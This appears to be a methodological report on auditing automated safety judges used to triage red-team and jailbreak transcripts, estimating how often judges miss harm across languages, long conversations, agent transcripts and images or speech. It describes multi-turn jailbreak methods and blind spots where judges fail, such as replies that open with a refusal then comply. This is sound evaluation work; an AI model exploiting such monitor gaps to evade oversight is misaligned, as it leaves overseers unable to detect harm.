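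Annotators applied the rubric differently too. One model explained how to make fake videos of a public figure and added a warning. The Cantonese annotator had misgivings but judged this reply acceptable under the guidelines. Elsewhere, annotators rejected replies that combined a warning with harmful detail. The French and English annotators also disagreed about two similar replies on disabling copyright protection, because the French annotator considered the detail usable and the English one did not.

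Translation can change how harmful a prompt is. In English, one prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting. The Malay version used "menyalin", which means "copy" and sounds innocent. A reply that would be harmful in answer to the English prompt might therefore be harmless in answer to the Malay one.

The published rates also come from a single run per language. The institutes repeated runs in English and Japanese and considered the results consistent, but they did not repeat runs in most languages.

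### Two benchmarks of South Asian languages

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) checked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as a judge in 12 languages. They wrote 500 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics, and native speakers translated them. Ten models answered every prompt in every language, producing 60,000 replies. GPT-4o labelled each reply safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators then labelled 3,000 of the replies, balanced across languages, models and types of harm.

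Cohen's kappa between the judge and the annotators averaged 0.64 across the types of harm and 0.63 across languages, only slightly below the 0.67 between annotators. By language, it ranged from 0.57 for Nepali to 0.69 for Hindi. Chance could explain this difference, though the ranking looks plausible because Hindi has far more text online than Nepali. With about 250 replies per language, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.04. If the judge were equally good in all 12 languages, the highest and lowest kappas would typically differ by about 0.13, close to the observed 0.12.

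These kappas also reflect disagreements unrelated to missed harm. The definition of "safe" covers appropriate refusals, so a plain refusal fits two of the four labels. "Unsafe" covers misleading replies as well as dangerous ones. The annotators' guidelines included a rule to choose "unsafe" if a reply felt 60% likely to be unsafe, but the judge's prompt did not. Some apparent misses may therefore result from the different instructions.

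A separate analysis of 400 replies found 33 unsafe replies that the judge had labelled safe and 15 harmless ones that it had labelled unsafe. The published rates of 8.25% and 3.8% use all 400 replies as the denominator, so neither is a false-negative or false-positive rate. In the full run, the judge labelled 18.7% of replies unsafe. If it did the same for these 400, it flagged about 75, of which about 60 were unsafe, and missed 33 of about 93 unsafe replies, or 35%. This estimate is rough because the 400 came from a stratified sample that may have had a different mix. It also leaves out any unsafe replies that the judge labelled as refusals or ambiguous.

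Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) studied Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi in *IndicSafeEval*. They rewrote 300 harmful questions using six persuasive techniques, such as citing an authority or claiming to be writing a play. They then used Google Translate to translate the 1,800 English prompts into each language. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the replies of five open models, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

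One of the five, Llama-3-Nanda-10B, had an attack success rate of 68.3% in Hindi but only 26.2% in Bengali and 23.2% in Punjabi. Its developers trained it mainly on Hindi and English. Mondal and colleagues warn that a low rate may reflect short or incoherent replies caused by poor command of a language, rather than better safety. A judge that missed more harm in Punjabi than in Hindi would also lower the Punjabi rate. Comparing attack success across languages therefore requires a separate estimate of the judge's miss rate in each.

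All four of these languages also appear in IndicSafe, but a team can't combine the two benchmarks' results. The benchmarks used different judges and prompts, and one used native translators while the other used software. IndicSafe limited replies to 200 tokens, which may have cut some off before any harmful detail. It sorts replies into categories, while IndicSafeEval applies a cutoff to a severity scale, and moving that cutoff would change the number of replies counted as harmful. Even if the replies were the same, kappa for four categories would not be comparable to agreement on a yes-or-no label.

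### Translating replies and judging them again

A team that can't find native readers may translate replies into English and have the judge grade them again. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy did this in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (October 2026). They gave harmful requests in seven languages to ten models that could fetch web pages. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful.

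For English, Chinese and Hindi, a native speaker of each language scored 400 replies and gave the same score as GPT-4o on 85%, 81% and 78% of them, respectively. The study had no native annotators for Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole, so the researchers translated samples of replies into English with NLLB, an open translation model, and GPT-4o scored the translations by the same rubric. Some of these replies answered requests written in the same language, and others answered English requests that included an instruction to reply in Igbo or Swahili.

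The samples deliberately contained about equal numbers of replies that GPT-4o had classified as harmful and as benign. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Replies | Number | Same label after translation | Benign label became harmful | Harmful label became benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo request | 163 | 72.4% | 31 of 87 (36%) | 14 of 76 |
| Swahili request | 148 | 83.1% | 18 of 72 (25%) | 7 of 76 |
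| Igbo reply required | 169 | 85.8% | 20 of 88 (23%) | 4 of 81 |
| Swahili reply required | 171 | 90.1% | 8 of 86 (9%) | 9 of 85 |
| Lao request | 75 | 82.7% | 10 of 38 (26%) | 3 of 37 |
| Haitian Creole request | 76 | 94.7% | 3 of 39 (8%) | 1 of 37 |

For Igbo and Swahili, agreement ranged from 72.4% to 90.1%. Translation led to more harmful labels for both sets of Igbo replies and for replies to Swahili requests, and all three shifts were statistically significant. The Lao shift was in the same direction, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

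The fourth column would give elusion rates only if the labels on the English versions were correct. In that case, over a third of the replies to Igbo requests that GPT-4o passed would be harmful. Nawal and colleagues also translated some of the replies with Microsoft's translator. For Igbo requests, GPT-4o gave the NLLB and Microsoft translations the same label only 72.6% of the time, and it agreed on the original and the Microsoft translation at the same rate. Changing the translator altered the verdicts as often as translating the reply did, so much of the disagreement may be noise from translation. Many of the changes were also borderline. When only scores of 4 or 5 counted as harmful, agreement between the original and NLLB versions was about 90% or higher.

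Gemini 3.1 Pro, a second judge, read replies in the original four languages and labelled fewer of them harmful than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o had chosen the harmful label in most of the disagreements, so by this check its main fault was false alarms rather than missed harm. In a third check, GPT-5.4 mini categorized replies that GPT-4o had passed. It classed between 1.6% and 6.6% of those to Igbo requests as at least partly harmful, depending on the group of target models. That is far below the 36% from translation, though the samples differed. Without labels from native speakers, nobody can tell which figure is closest to the truth.

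The third check also shows why a low elusion rate in Igbo may be weak evidence of the judge's accuracy. If a model can't carry out harmful requests, its replies contain little harm for the judge to miss. Among the passed replies from the smallest models, 71% of those to Igbo requests were unusable, for example because the model had misunderstood the task, and only 27% were refusals. For English requests, 24% were unusable and 70% were refusals.

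Translation can reveal harm that a judge missed because it reads the original language badly. It can also create false misses, for instance by turning a garbled reply into fluent instructions, or hide real harm by replacing a key word with a milder one, as happened with "forge" in Malay. IndicSafeEval checked its translated prompts by converting each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. Average similarity was between 0.84 and 0.88, where 1 is identical. Such a check may miss one softened verb in a long prompt.

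Re-judging is best for choosing which transcripts native readers should see first. A team can put replies that the judge passed originally but flagged after translation into a separate stratum and sample them more heavily, using the weights described earlier, as long as it also samples replies that the judge passed both times.

### Labelling a sample in one language

The team should first check which language the replies are in. In the joint exercise, 62% of the outputs for the Japanese AILuminate prompts were in English. One model answered over 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. One model answered 50% of the Cantonese prompts in English and 42% in Mandarin, while the other answered 43% in Mandarin and 42% in a mixture of Mandarin and Cantonese. A stratum defined by the prompt's language could therefore contain few replies in that language, and its miss rate would largely reflect how the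 judge handles English or Mandarin.

A language detector can sort the replies by the language each is written in, with a separate stratum for replies that mix languages. Nawal and colleagues used a detector to keep only replies in the expected language, which suited a test of translation. A triage audit has to include replies in other languages too. Mixed replies need readers who know every language used, because the harmful part may be in any of them.

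Each sample needs at least two native readers who can't see the judge's verdict, so that one can check the other's apparent misses and borderline cases. Machine translation is a poor substitute for native readers, and it can introduce errors even as an aid. IndicSafe's guidelines, for example, let annotators use Google Translate when needed, which could carry its mistakes into the reference labels. If a team can't find two native readers, it should report the language as unaudited instead of applying a miss rate measured in English.

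Readers also need to know which country's law and customs apply. In the joint exercise, the translator wrote the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong, but the replies were judged as if the users were Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a request for its full text no longer tested whether a model would help with infringement. Customs affect how models refuse. Farsi replies often explained the problem first and declined later, or offered a legal alternative without declining. A reader who expects a refusal to open with "I cannot" may misclassify these replies. The rubric should settle such points for each language but keep the same threshold for harm. Otherwise, differences between languages may come from the rubric.

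Each language needs a large enough sample of its own. Suppose a team has 40 confirmed findings in Swahili and 1,000 discarded Swahili transcripts. If native readers label 100 of the discarded transcripts and find them all benign, then by the rule of three, there could still be about 30 misses among the 1,000, a false-negative rate of 43%. To show that the judge misses no more than 20% of harmful transcripts, the team has to rule out more than 10 misses. Readers would need to label about 300 discarded transcripts and find no misses, or about 260 after correcting for there being only 1,000 to sample from.

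Measuring the false-negative rate directly takes more labelled replies. When the rate is near 50%, a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires about 100 harmful replies. In the Japanese counts, 14% of the replies were unacceptable, so a random sample would need about 700 replies to contain 100 unacceptable ones. IndicSafe had about 250 labelled replies per language. If a fifth of those were unsafe, the margin of error would be about 14 points, which is too wide to rank most languages.

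A team with a small budget may have to choose between covering many languages and learning much about any one of them. Suppose it reads 50 discarded transcripts in each of six languages, whose discard piles are the same size, and finds no misses. The upper bound on the elusion rate is 1% for the six piles together but 6% for each language alone. The team can report the combined bound, but it can't claim that the judge works in all six languages, because most of the misses could be in one of them.

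## Audits by conversation length and modality

A team can treat long conversations, or replies to images and speech, as further strata and sample each one as it would a language. Unlike with a single written reply, the amount of material the judge reads can vary. In a long conversation, it may grade only the last reply, each reply on its own or the whole transcript. For images or sound, it may get only a caption or a transcription. However good the judge is, it will miss harm that lies outside what it reads, and the audit won't count that miss if the human labellers read the same extract.

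### The last reply, each reply or the whole transcript

Suppose 100 long transcripts are harmful. In 60, the final reply is harmful, and in 25, only an earlier reply is. In the other 15, no single reply would count as harmful, but together the replies amount to usable instructions. The table assumes a judge that makes no mistakes about the text it reads.

| What the judge reads | Misses, if people label the whole transcript | Misses, if people label only what the judge read |
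|---|---|---|
| Final reply | 40 | 0 |
| Each reply on its own | 15 | 0 |
| Whole transcript | 0 | 0 |

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, built a benchmark by running existing attacks on small open models and keeping the prompts that worked best. For multi-turn attacks, their judge receives the full conversation but labels only the final reply. To test the judge, three experts labelled the final replies of 100 conversations. The judge matched the experts on all 91 replies where they were unanimous and matched the majority on seven of the other nine, for a total of 98 out of 100.

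The judge's labels for final replies appear to closely match those of experts. It made two errors on 100 replies, so the 95% interval for its error rate is about 0.2% to 7%. But the published figures don't show how many of the replies were harmful, or whether the two errors were misses. If both were, the false-negative rate would be 4% with 50 harmful replies and 20% with 10.

Zhang and colleagues warn that attacks which spread harmful content over several replies "may be underpenalized". How much this matters depends on the attack. The Context Compliance Attack in the benchmark uses an invented conversation in which the model has already agreed to help. The model then writes only one reply, so grading that reply is enough. Speak Easy, another attack in the benchmark, splits a harmful request into three questions that each look harmless. The three answers could be harmful together even if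 the last one is not. The 98% agreement doesn't measure how often that happens, because the experts also applied the rubric only to the last reply.

Grading every reply separately would catch harm in the earlier ones, but it also gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. In the running example, the judge wrongly flags 0.84% of benign transcripts. If it wrongly flagged individual replies at the same rate, and independently, it would flag 8% of benign conversations with ten replies and 57% of those with a hundred. Errors within one conversation are probably correlated, which would lower these figures. Even so, a team with too many false alarms to review may raise the judge's cut-off, which would make the judge miss more harmful transcripts.

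### Two judges on scripted conversations

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a wider range of target models. Its benchmark contains 10,389 attacks, each with two to six user messages that stay the same whatever the model replies. People labelled a sample of the results from five target models. Llama Guard's labels matched theirs on 77% to 93% of items, depending on the target model, while Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.12 to 0.83.

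The paper reports agreement, kappa and the false-positive rate for Llama Guard and for a prompted GPT model, but no miss rates or sample sizes. A sample size of 149 items per target model reproduces all 30 published figures and implies the following counts.

| Target model | Harmful items | Llama Guard agreement | Llama Guard kappa | Llama Guard misses | GPT judge misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
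| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 134 | 77.2% | 0.145 | 25 (19%) | 129 (96%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 140 | 79.2% | 0.124 | 26 (19%) | 127 (91%) |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 104 | 77.9% | 0.526 | 25 (24%) | 11 (11%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 138 | 79.2% | 0.338 | 31 (22%) | 11 (8%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 108 | 92.6% | 0.827 | 10 (9%) | 80 (74%) |

Llama Guard had a much higher kappa on Gemini's replies than on Qwen's, but it missed a slightly larger share of Gemini's harmful replies. Kappa was low for Qwen mainly because only 9 of the 149 items were benign.

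A miss rate measured on one target model can be badly wrong for another. The GPT judge missed 8% of the harmful items from GPT-4.1-mini. On Qwen, it caught 13 harmful items and missed 127. A team that applied the 8% rate to those 13 findings would have estimated about one miss.

The 96% and 91% figures may not apply to the GPT judge used for the paper's main results. In the human-labelled sample, the GPT judge flagged 3% of DeepSeek's items, 9% of Qwen's and 19% of Llama's, but the corresponding attack success rates in the main results were 27%, 48% and 63%. Llama Guard flagged similar shares in both, so an unusual sample probably doesn't explain the difference. The paper names GPT-4o-mini as the judge in its main results but GPT-4.1-mini in the caption to the human evaluation, so the two sets of results may come from different judge models.

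These samples also do not resemble a discard pile, because between 70% and 94% of the items were harmful. Llama Guard passed 31 of the DeepSeek items, and 25 of those were harmful. That is an elusion rate of 81%, but it does not indicate the rate in an ordinary exercise. Song and colleagues' method of building the benchmark may also make the judges look more accurate than they are. They added a generated script only if at least 75% of the verdicts on it, across several target models and judges, were "harmful". This rule would tend to exclude scripts that produced harm the judges overlooked.

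The GPT judge's prompt has one slot for a request and one for a response, which suits a single exchange better than a conversation. In one published example, the user ends by asking GPT-4.1-mini to summarise the steps it supposedly gave earlier for collecting people's private data, and the model declines. The user's messages followed a fixed script, so this request isn't evidence that the model ever gave those steps. But a judge given only the refusal would label the conversation benign even if the model had given them.

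Song and colleagues also report that the advantage of multi-turn attacks over single-turn ones grew with the number of turns. They don't give the judges' error rates by number of turns. The measured growth would be too small if the judges missed more harm in longer conversations, and too large if they raised more false alarms in them.

### When the verdict determines the length

Comparing miss rates between short and long transcripts is harder if the judge's scores determine when a conversation ends. In *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), an attacker model held 15 conversations of up to ten rounds with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The same three models served as judges, each scoring the current reply from 1 (hard refusal) to 5 (full compliance) without seeing earlier ones. A conversation stopped and counted as a jailbreak once at least two judges scored a reply 4 or higher.

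All three judges gave four conversations a score of at least 4. The judges mostly disagreed about whether a reply deserved a 1 or a 2, where a 2 means a refusal that acknowledges the topic or offers alternatives. Triage would discard replies with either score. The judges also differed in how often they gave a 3, meaning general content that nobody could act on directly. That difference matters more for misses, because several such replies might add up to something usable, and the scoring had no rule for combining rounds.

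Without human labels, this agreement can't show how many jailbreaks the panel missed. The study produced about 112 scored replies, and only 11 conversations ended without a jailbreak. One person could have read all 11 and counted the misses.

The published averages imply that all 11 discarded conversations ran for the full ten rounds, while the four jailbreaks took one or two. If the judges had missed a harmful reply in round two, the attacker would have continued, and the miss would have ended up in a ten-round transcript. In any pipeline that stops at the first flagged reply, misses will therefore be concentrated in long transcripts, even if length doesn't affect the judge's accuracy.

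Longer conversations can also lower the elusion rate without any improvement in the judge, because the later turns contain little harm to miss if the attacker stops pursuing its goal. In preliminary runs longer than about 15 turns, Owiredu-Ashley's attacker gradually abandoned its objective and began thanking the target model for its insights.

To test whether length itself causes misses, a team can take replies that people have confirmed as harmful, surround each with increasing amounts of harmless conversation, and have the judge grade every version. Eiras and colleagues used this design to test writing style, and 50 replies would again be enough to detect a large effect. If the judge missed 2 of the 50 in one-page transcripts and 15 in thirty-page ones, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The team would still need a random sample of long transcripts to estimate how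 many harmful ones the judge missed, since real harm may be subtler than the inserted replies.

### Searching agent transcripts

Transcripts of AI agents, which work on a task by calling tools repeatedly, can be much longer than conversations. *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a review of 6,390 agent transcripts. They came from nine models, which each made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity puzzles. Most transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages, and many exceeded 10,000 words. The puzzles tested what the models could do, and the reviewers mainly looked for faults that would distort the results, such as refusals and broken tools.

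They first read failed attempts at ten of the tasks, then used programs to check for the problems they had found. They counted messages and found that about 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long. In those transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were refusals, mostly entered through the tool for submitting answers. They also searched for keywords and found a standard apology in 30% of that model's transcripts. Of a second model's transcripts, 10% contained the apology and 31% contained a usage-policy warning.

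To find statements with less predictable wording, the UK AI Security Institute had GPT-4.1 check each message separately for a given statement or its equivalent. On ten tasks that no model had solved, three of the older models said the task was impossible, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20% to 60% of their messages, while the newest model from each developer almost never did.

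The reviewers first scanned whole transcripts, then found that scanning message by message was more reliable, though they give no figures for the difference. This supports splitting up long transcripts only when the target fits in one message, as a refusal does. The reviewers spot-checked positive and negative results and acknowledge that statistical validation would have been better, so the scanner's miss rate is unknown.

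The scanner also read only the models' commentary, not their tool calls or hidden reasoning. One of the newest models left more than three-quarters of its commentary messages empty. A harm judge that read only commentary would have almost nothing to grade in those transcripts, even if the agent had run a destructive command. Auditors who don't read the tool calls will miss the same harmful transcripts.

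Checking each statement against 90 failed attempts cost about £30, or roughly 33p per transcript. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100 per statement, and probably less, because failed attempts tend to be longer. Human reading is far more expensive, since a 10,000-word transcript takes 40 minutes at 250 words a minute, and a sample of 500 would take more than 330 hours.

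### Sampling whole transcripts or segments

When some transcripts take much longer to read than others, the number of transcripts is a poor measure of the budget. A standard extension of Neyman allocation takes the reading time into account:

n_h proportional to N_h × S_h ÷ √c_h

Here c_h is the time needed to read one transcript in stratum h, and N_h and S_h are the stratum's size and standard deviation, as before. If transcripts in one stratum take 20 times as long to read as those in the others, the number read from that stratum, relative to the others, is about 4.5 times smaller than under Neyman's original formula.

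The earlier example had 7,000 short English transcripts, 2,000 non-English and 600 long ones. Suppose a long transcript takes 40 minutes to review and any other takes two.

| Allocation | Short English | Non-English | Long | Reading time | Standard error of total misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 223 | 197 | 80 | 67 hours | 49 |
| Adjusted for reading time | 347 | 306 | 28 | 40 hours | 49 |

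The adjusted plan estimates the total just as precisely in 27 fewer hours, but its estimate for long transcripts is less precise. If readers find 3 misses among the 28 sampled long transcripts, the 95% interval for that stratum runs from 14 to 169 misses, compared with 27 to 113 under the original plan. A team that suspects its judge fails on long transcripts should use the original plan's larger sample.

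An audit can also cut the long transcripts into segments and have readers label a random sample of those. Turning segment labels into transcript labels is difficult. The natural rule is that a transcript is harmful if any of its segments is, but readers who see only some of the segments can't apply it. If one of a transcript's 20 segments is harmful and readers look at four, they have a 20% chance of seeing it. A transcript with three harmful segments is more likely to be caught, so multiplying the number of transcripts caught by five would give it too much weight.

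To correct for this, readers who find a harmful segment go through the rest of that transcript and count its harmful segments, k. Then

misses ≈ (M ÷ m) × sum, over the harmful segments found, of 1 ÷ k

where M is the number of segments in the stratum and m the number in the random sample. With 20 segments each, the 600 long transcripts contain 12,000 segments. Suppose the team samples 800, at two minutes each, and finds six harmful ones. Three come from transcripts with one harmful segment, and three from transcripts with three. The estimate is 15 × (3 + 1), or 60 misses. Without the correction it would be 90.

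The initial reading takes about 27 hours, as long as reading 40 whole transcripts. If every missed transcript has just one harmful segment, the two plans are about equally precise. Reading segments is more precise when harm recurs within a transcript, because readers then find more of the missed transcripts in the same initial reading time. The follow-up reading takes some extra time.

Reader errors are a greater problem with segments. A reader who wrongly calls 1% of benign segments harmful would report about eight false positives in 800, which may be more than the number of truly harmful segments. A second person can catch these errors by doing the follow-up reading. Readers also need the original request and some of the preceding text, since a list of chemicals may look innocent without the question it answers. If no single segment is harmful, as in 15 of the 100 transcripts at the start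 of this section, segment sampling will never find the harm, so auditors have to spend some of the budget on whole transcripts.

### Images, speech and video

When a conversation includes images or sound, a program turns them into text before the judge reads the transcript, so the judge may lack the evidence even if the transcript is complete. Whether this matters depends on whether the harm is in the media or in the written text. The *SARSteer* study gave models harmful questions as speech, but the models replied in writing, and the judge graded those written replies.

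As mentioned earlier, the judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe replies, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 4.6% for its false-negative rate. It also wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 other replies, a false-positive rate of nearly 14%. These figures come from grading text replies to spoken questions. They can't be applied to a model that answers in speech, where a threatening tone or an imitation of a real person's voice could itself make a reply harmful.

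The recordings were also unusually easy to transcribe because the researchers made them from written questions with text-to-speech software, so the exact wording was available. A red team that records people in noisy rooms would have to rely on speech recognition, and small errors could change a verdict. *SARSteer* pairs each harmful question with a similarly worded harmless one, such as making a fake bank statement and obtaining an official one. If speech recognition got the word "fake" wrong, the judge might be given what looks like an ordinary question about banking.

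The written part of the prompt doesn't show whether the request is harmful in such cases, because it asked the model to generate detailed steps for the question in the audio, whatever the question was. Attacks on models that accept images can work similarly, with harmful content in the picture and harmless text beside it. A caption that describes the picture as a numbered list on a white background would leave out the harmful words.

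*Lingua-SafetyBench*, which combines images and text in ten languages, reports that its judge agreed with people about 93% of the time on average. If 30% of the replies were harmful, the judge could have missed anywhere from none to 23% of the harmful ones. Agreement could also be much lower in one language, since nine languages at 95% and one at 75% average 93%.

A team whose judge reads captions or transcriptions can separate the judge's errors from those caused by converting media to text by labelling its sample twice. Readers first label the text that the judge received, then look at or listen to the original and label it again. Suppose they find 100 harmful transcripts in a sample from the whole corpus using the originals, but can recognise only 80 of them from the text. If the judge flags 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20, its sensitivity is 90% by the text labels and 72% by the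 labels on the originals. The team needs a better judge or a lower cut-off to catch the 8 it missed among the 80, but better captions or a judge that can take the media directly to catch the other 20.

Even a judge that takes media directly may receive only part of it. For video, a program may pass it one frame every ten seconds, so a two-second scene has a 20% chance of appearing in the frames the judge sees. People who label only those frames will miss the same scenes, so at least some of them have to watch the whole video, with sound.

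## How studies and developers report triage errors

A reader can usually calculate a judge's false-negative rate if people labelled a random sample of everything the judge graded, even if the paper prints the wrong figure or none. This is impossible if people looked only at the replies the judge flagged. Published red-team studies use both designs and several in between, and few print the full two-by-two table of judge verdicts against human labels.

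### Sampling all the replies, and dividing by the right number

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus on 60 harmful requests. Each request appeared in English and in Hausa, a West African language, and in four time frames, such as asking how people did something five years ago, for a total of 480 prompts and 1,440 replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as judge, called 933 of the replies (64.8%) unsafe, and two safety experts then labelled a random sample of 270.

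This design suits the purpose, because replies that the judge passed could enter the sample as easily as flagged ones. (The paper also calls the sample stratified but doesn't name the strata. If some groups had a higher chance of selection, the figures below would need weights.)

The paper reports 86.7% agreement between the judge and experts, 94.4% precision, a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%. It describes the false-negative rate as the judge missing one violation in ten. However, the 9.6% is the 26 missed violations divided by all 270 replies, including the safe ones, so it is not the share of violations that the judge missed.

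The other figures are enough to rebuild the table. Agreement on 234 of 270 replies leaves 36 errors, so there were 10 false alarms alongside the 26 misses. With 10 false alarms, precision is 94.4% only if the judge flagged between 177 and 180 replies. The paper also gives a kappa of 0.692, and 177 flagged replies reproduce that value exactly:

| | Experts: unsafe | Experts: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
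| Judge: unsafe | 167 | 10 | 177 |
| Judge: safe | 26 | 67 | 93 |
| Total | 193 | 77 | 270 |

The paper describes this kappa as agreement between the two experts, so the match may be a coincidence, or the paper may have mislabelled the judge's kappa. Either way, all the tables that fit the other figures give nearly the same rates.

The judge missed 26 of 193 unsafe replies, or 13.5% (95% interval 9% to 19%). Those 26 were among 93 replies that it passed, an elusion rate of 28%, so the 507 replies it passed in the full run probably include about 142 unsafe ones (95% interval 97 to 194). It also flagged 10 of 77 safe replies as unsafe, a false-positive rate of 13%, which contradicts the paper's comment that the judge is rarely too strict. The judge's confidence averaged 0.99, although the judge disagreed with the experts on more than one reply in eight.

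Two other papers described earlier made the same mistake with the denominator. The IndicSafe rates in the table are rough estimates.

| Study | Published miss rate | Calculation behind it | False-negative rate | Elusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said and Sani | 9.6% | 26 ÷ 270 | 13.5% | 28% |
| SARSteer | 0.6% | 3 ÷ 500 | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| IndicSafe | 8.25% | 33 ÷ 400 | about 35% | about 10% |

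A quick way to spot the error is to add a paper's false-negative and false-positive rates. If the sum equals the disagreement rate, both rates use the whole sample as their denominator. Correct rates always add up to more than the disagreement rate if the judge made both kinds of error. In Said and Sani's paper, the reported rates of 9.6% and 3.7% add up to 13.3%, the disagreement rate implied by 86.7% agreement. The correct rates add up to 26.5%.

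### Audits of disputed replies, and second judges

Most replies in a random sample are easy to label. The 240-reply audit in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, described earlier, instead focused on replies where automatic judges disagreed. The paper's main judge, Llama Guard, had graded 720 replies. Of the 240 that people labelled, 58 were harmful, 74 safe and 108 ambiguous.

On the 132 unambiguous replies, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times, Llama Guard 102 times and the HarmBench classifier 88 times. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* doesn't divide the errors into misses and false alarms. Llama Guard's 30 errors could all be false alarms or all be misses, so its false-negative rate on this sample could be anywhere from 0% to 52%. Even an exact figure would apply only to the sample, because the paper doesn't give each reply's chance of selection. The paper also warns that the label proportions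 do not estimate the attack success rate. The audit is still useful for comparing judges on hard cases and measuring how often people disagree about those cases.

The raters could have estimated the misses with the same effort by sampling slightly differently. Llama Guard called 285 of the 720 replies harmful and GPT-4o called 309 harmful, and they agreed on 87.8%. By the formula for recovering misses from agreement, GPT-4o flagged 56 of the 435 replies that Llama Guard passed. The raters could have labelled all 56 and a random 100 of the other 379. If they had found 30 harmful replies in the first group and 2 in the second, the estimate would have been 30 + 2 × 3.79, or about 38 misses, from 156 labels.

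Some studies use a second automated judge instead of human reviewers. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, trained reasoning models to recognise how an attack disguises a harmful request. They measured the improvement with Llama Guard, then used a judge based on a DeepSeek model to grade one trained model's 400 replies to HarmBench requests.

| | DeepSeek judge: unsafe | DeepSeek judge: safe | Total |
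|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard: unsafe | 36 | 26 | 62 |
| Llama Guard: safe | 13 | 325 | 338 |

The paper gives a false-negative rate of 41.94%, or 26 in 62. That describes the DeepSeek judge, with Llama Guard's labels taken as correct. But Llama Guard produced the main results, so its misses are the ones that matter. If the DeepSeek labels are correct instead, Llama Guard missed 13 of 49 unsafe replies, or 26.5%, with a 95% interval of 15% to 41%. The paper's false-positive rate for the DeepSeek judge, 13 in 338 or 3.85%, is then Llama Guard's elusion rate. (The audit also has five more unsafe replies than the main results, which put the attack success rate at 14.25%, or 57 in 400. The paper doesn't explain the difference.)

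Without human labels, nobody knows which judge was right in the 39 disputes. If reviewers agreed with Llama Guard on all of them, it would have no known misses. Reviewers could settle the disputes by reading those 39 replies, but they would also need to sample the 325 replies that both judges labeled safe, since both may have missed the same harmful ones.

The DeepSeek judge was not fully independent either, because a DeepSeek model had written the refusals and reasoning that the tested model learned from. A judge from the same family may be lenient towards replies in a familiar style. Said and Sani suspected this kind of bias in their own Gemini judge, so they had GPT-4o regrade 150 replies. GPT-4o rated 18% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies safe, while the Gemini judge rated 26% safe. Both judges rated 40% of Claude's replies safe. If the 150 replies were split evenly among the three models, the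 gap for Gemini 3 Pro is only four replies, which could be chance.

The improvement also looked smaller under the second judge. Llama Guard rated the original model's reply unsafe and the trained model's reply safe for 252 requests. The DeepSeek judge also rated the trained model's reply safe in 246 of these cases, but it rated the original reply unsafe in only 146 of them and safe in the other 100. Shen and colleagues inspected some of these 100 by hand and concluded that the DeepSeek judge mainly had a higher threshold for calling the original replies unsafe. A triage judge with the same threshold would have discarded those 100 original replies.

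### Rechecking only the apparent successes

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran a much larger exercise for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco attacked three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with requests from a list of 7,826 harmful ones. An automated scorer rated each reply during the attack. Franco then sent the replies it flagged to a panel of five judge models from different companies, and counted a jailbreak only if at least four agreed.

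The published counts total about 149,000 attempts. The panel reviewed 6,840 of them and confirmed 3,217. It removed many false alarms, but neither the panel nor any person looked at the other 142,000 or so. Franco says that the panel "filters precision, not recall" and calls the reported rates lower bounds.

How far the true rates lie above those bounds depends on the elusion rate, which nobody measured. If 0.1% of the unseen attempts were harmful, the scorer would have missed about 142 jailbreaks, or 4% of the total. At 1%, it would have missed about 1,420, or 31%. Reading a random 1,000 of the unseen attempts would have narrowed this range. If all 1,000 had been benign, the rule of three would have given upper bounds of about 430 misses and a 12% false-negative rate.

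Many of the unseen attempts need no reading because the model returned an empty reply, which can't be harmful and which a program can identify. On the two attack methods that all three models faced, Fable 5 returned an empty reply 44% of the time, Fable 5.1 24% and Opus 4.8 9%. A team can put these replies in a separate stratum and read only transcripts from the rest.

Some misses may also be among the 3,623 attempts that the panel saw and rejected. The judges varied widely in strictness, with Gemini 3.8 Flash calling 20.0% of the attempts harmful and the other four calling between 58.3% and 66.5% harmful. On the two shared attack methods, the success rate against Opus 4.8 is 5.76% under the four-vote rule, 10.39% if one vote is enough and 1.37% if all five judges must agree. About 725 attempts against Opus 4.8 therefore got one to three votes. A team with little time for reading could start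 with these rejects, because they are few and probably contain a much higher share of harmful replies than the unseen attempts.

Franco also read a small random sample of replies to Fable 5.1 attacks that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth of them opened with a refusal or an educational framing and then supplied what the attacker wanted. If the scorer relied on such openings, it would have discarded similar replies before the judges saw them, so anyone who samples the discards has to read each reply to the end.

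### When a success rate is a lower or an upper bound

Authors often call their attack success rates conservative, but whether a rate is too low or too high depends on which errors they have removed. For a judge's raw labels,

reported rate − true rate = (false alarms − misses) ÷ number of transcripts

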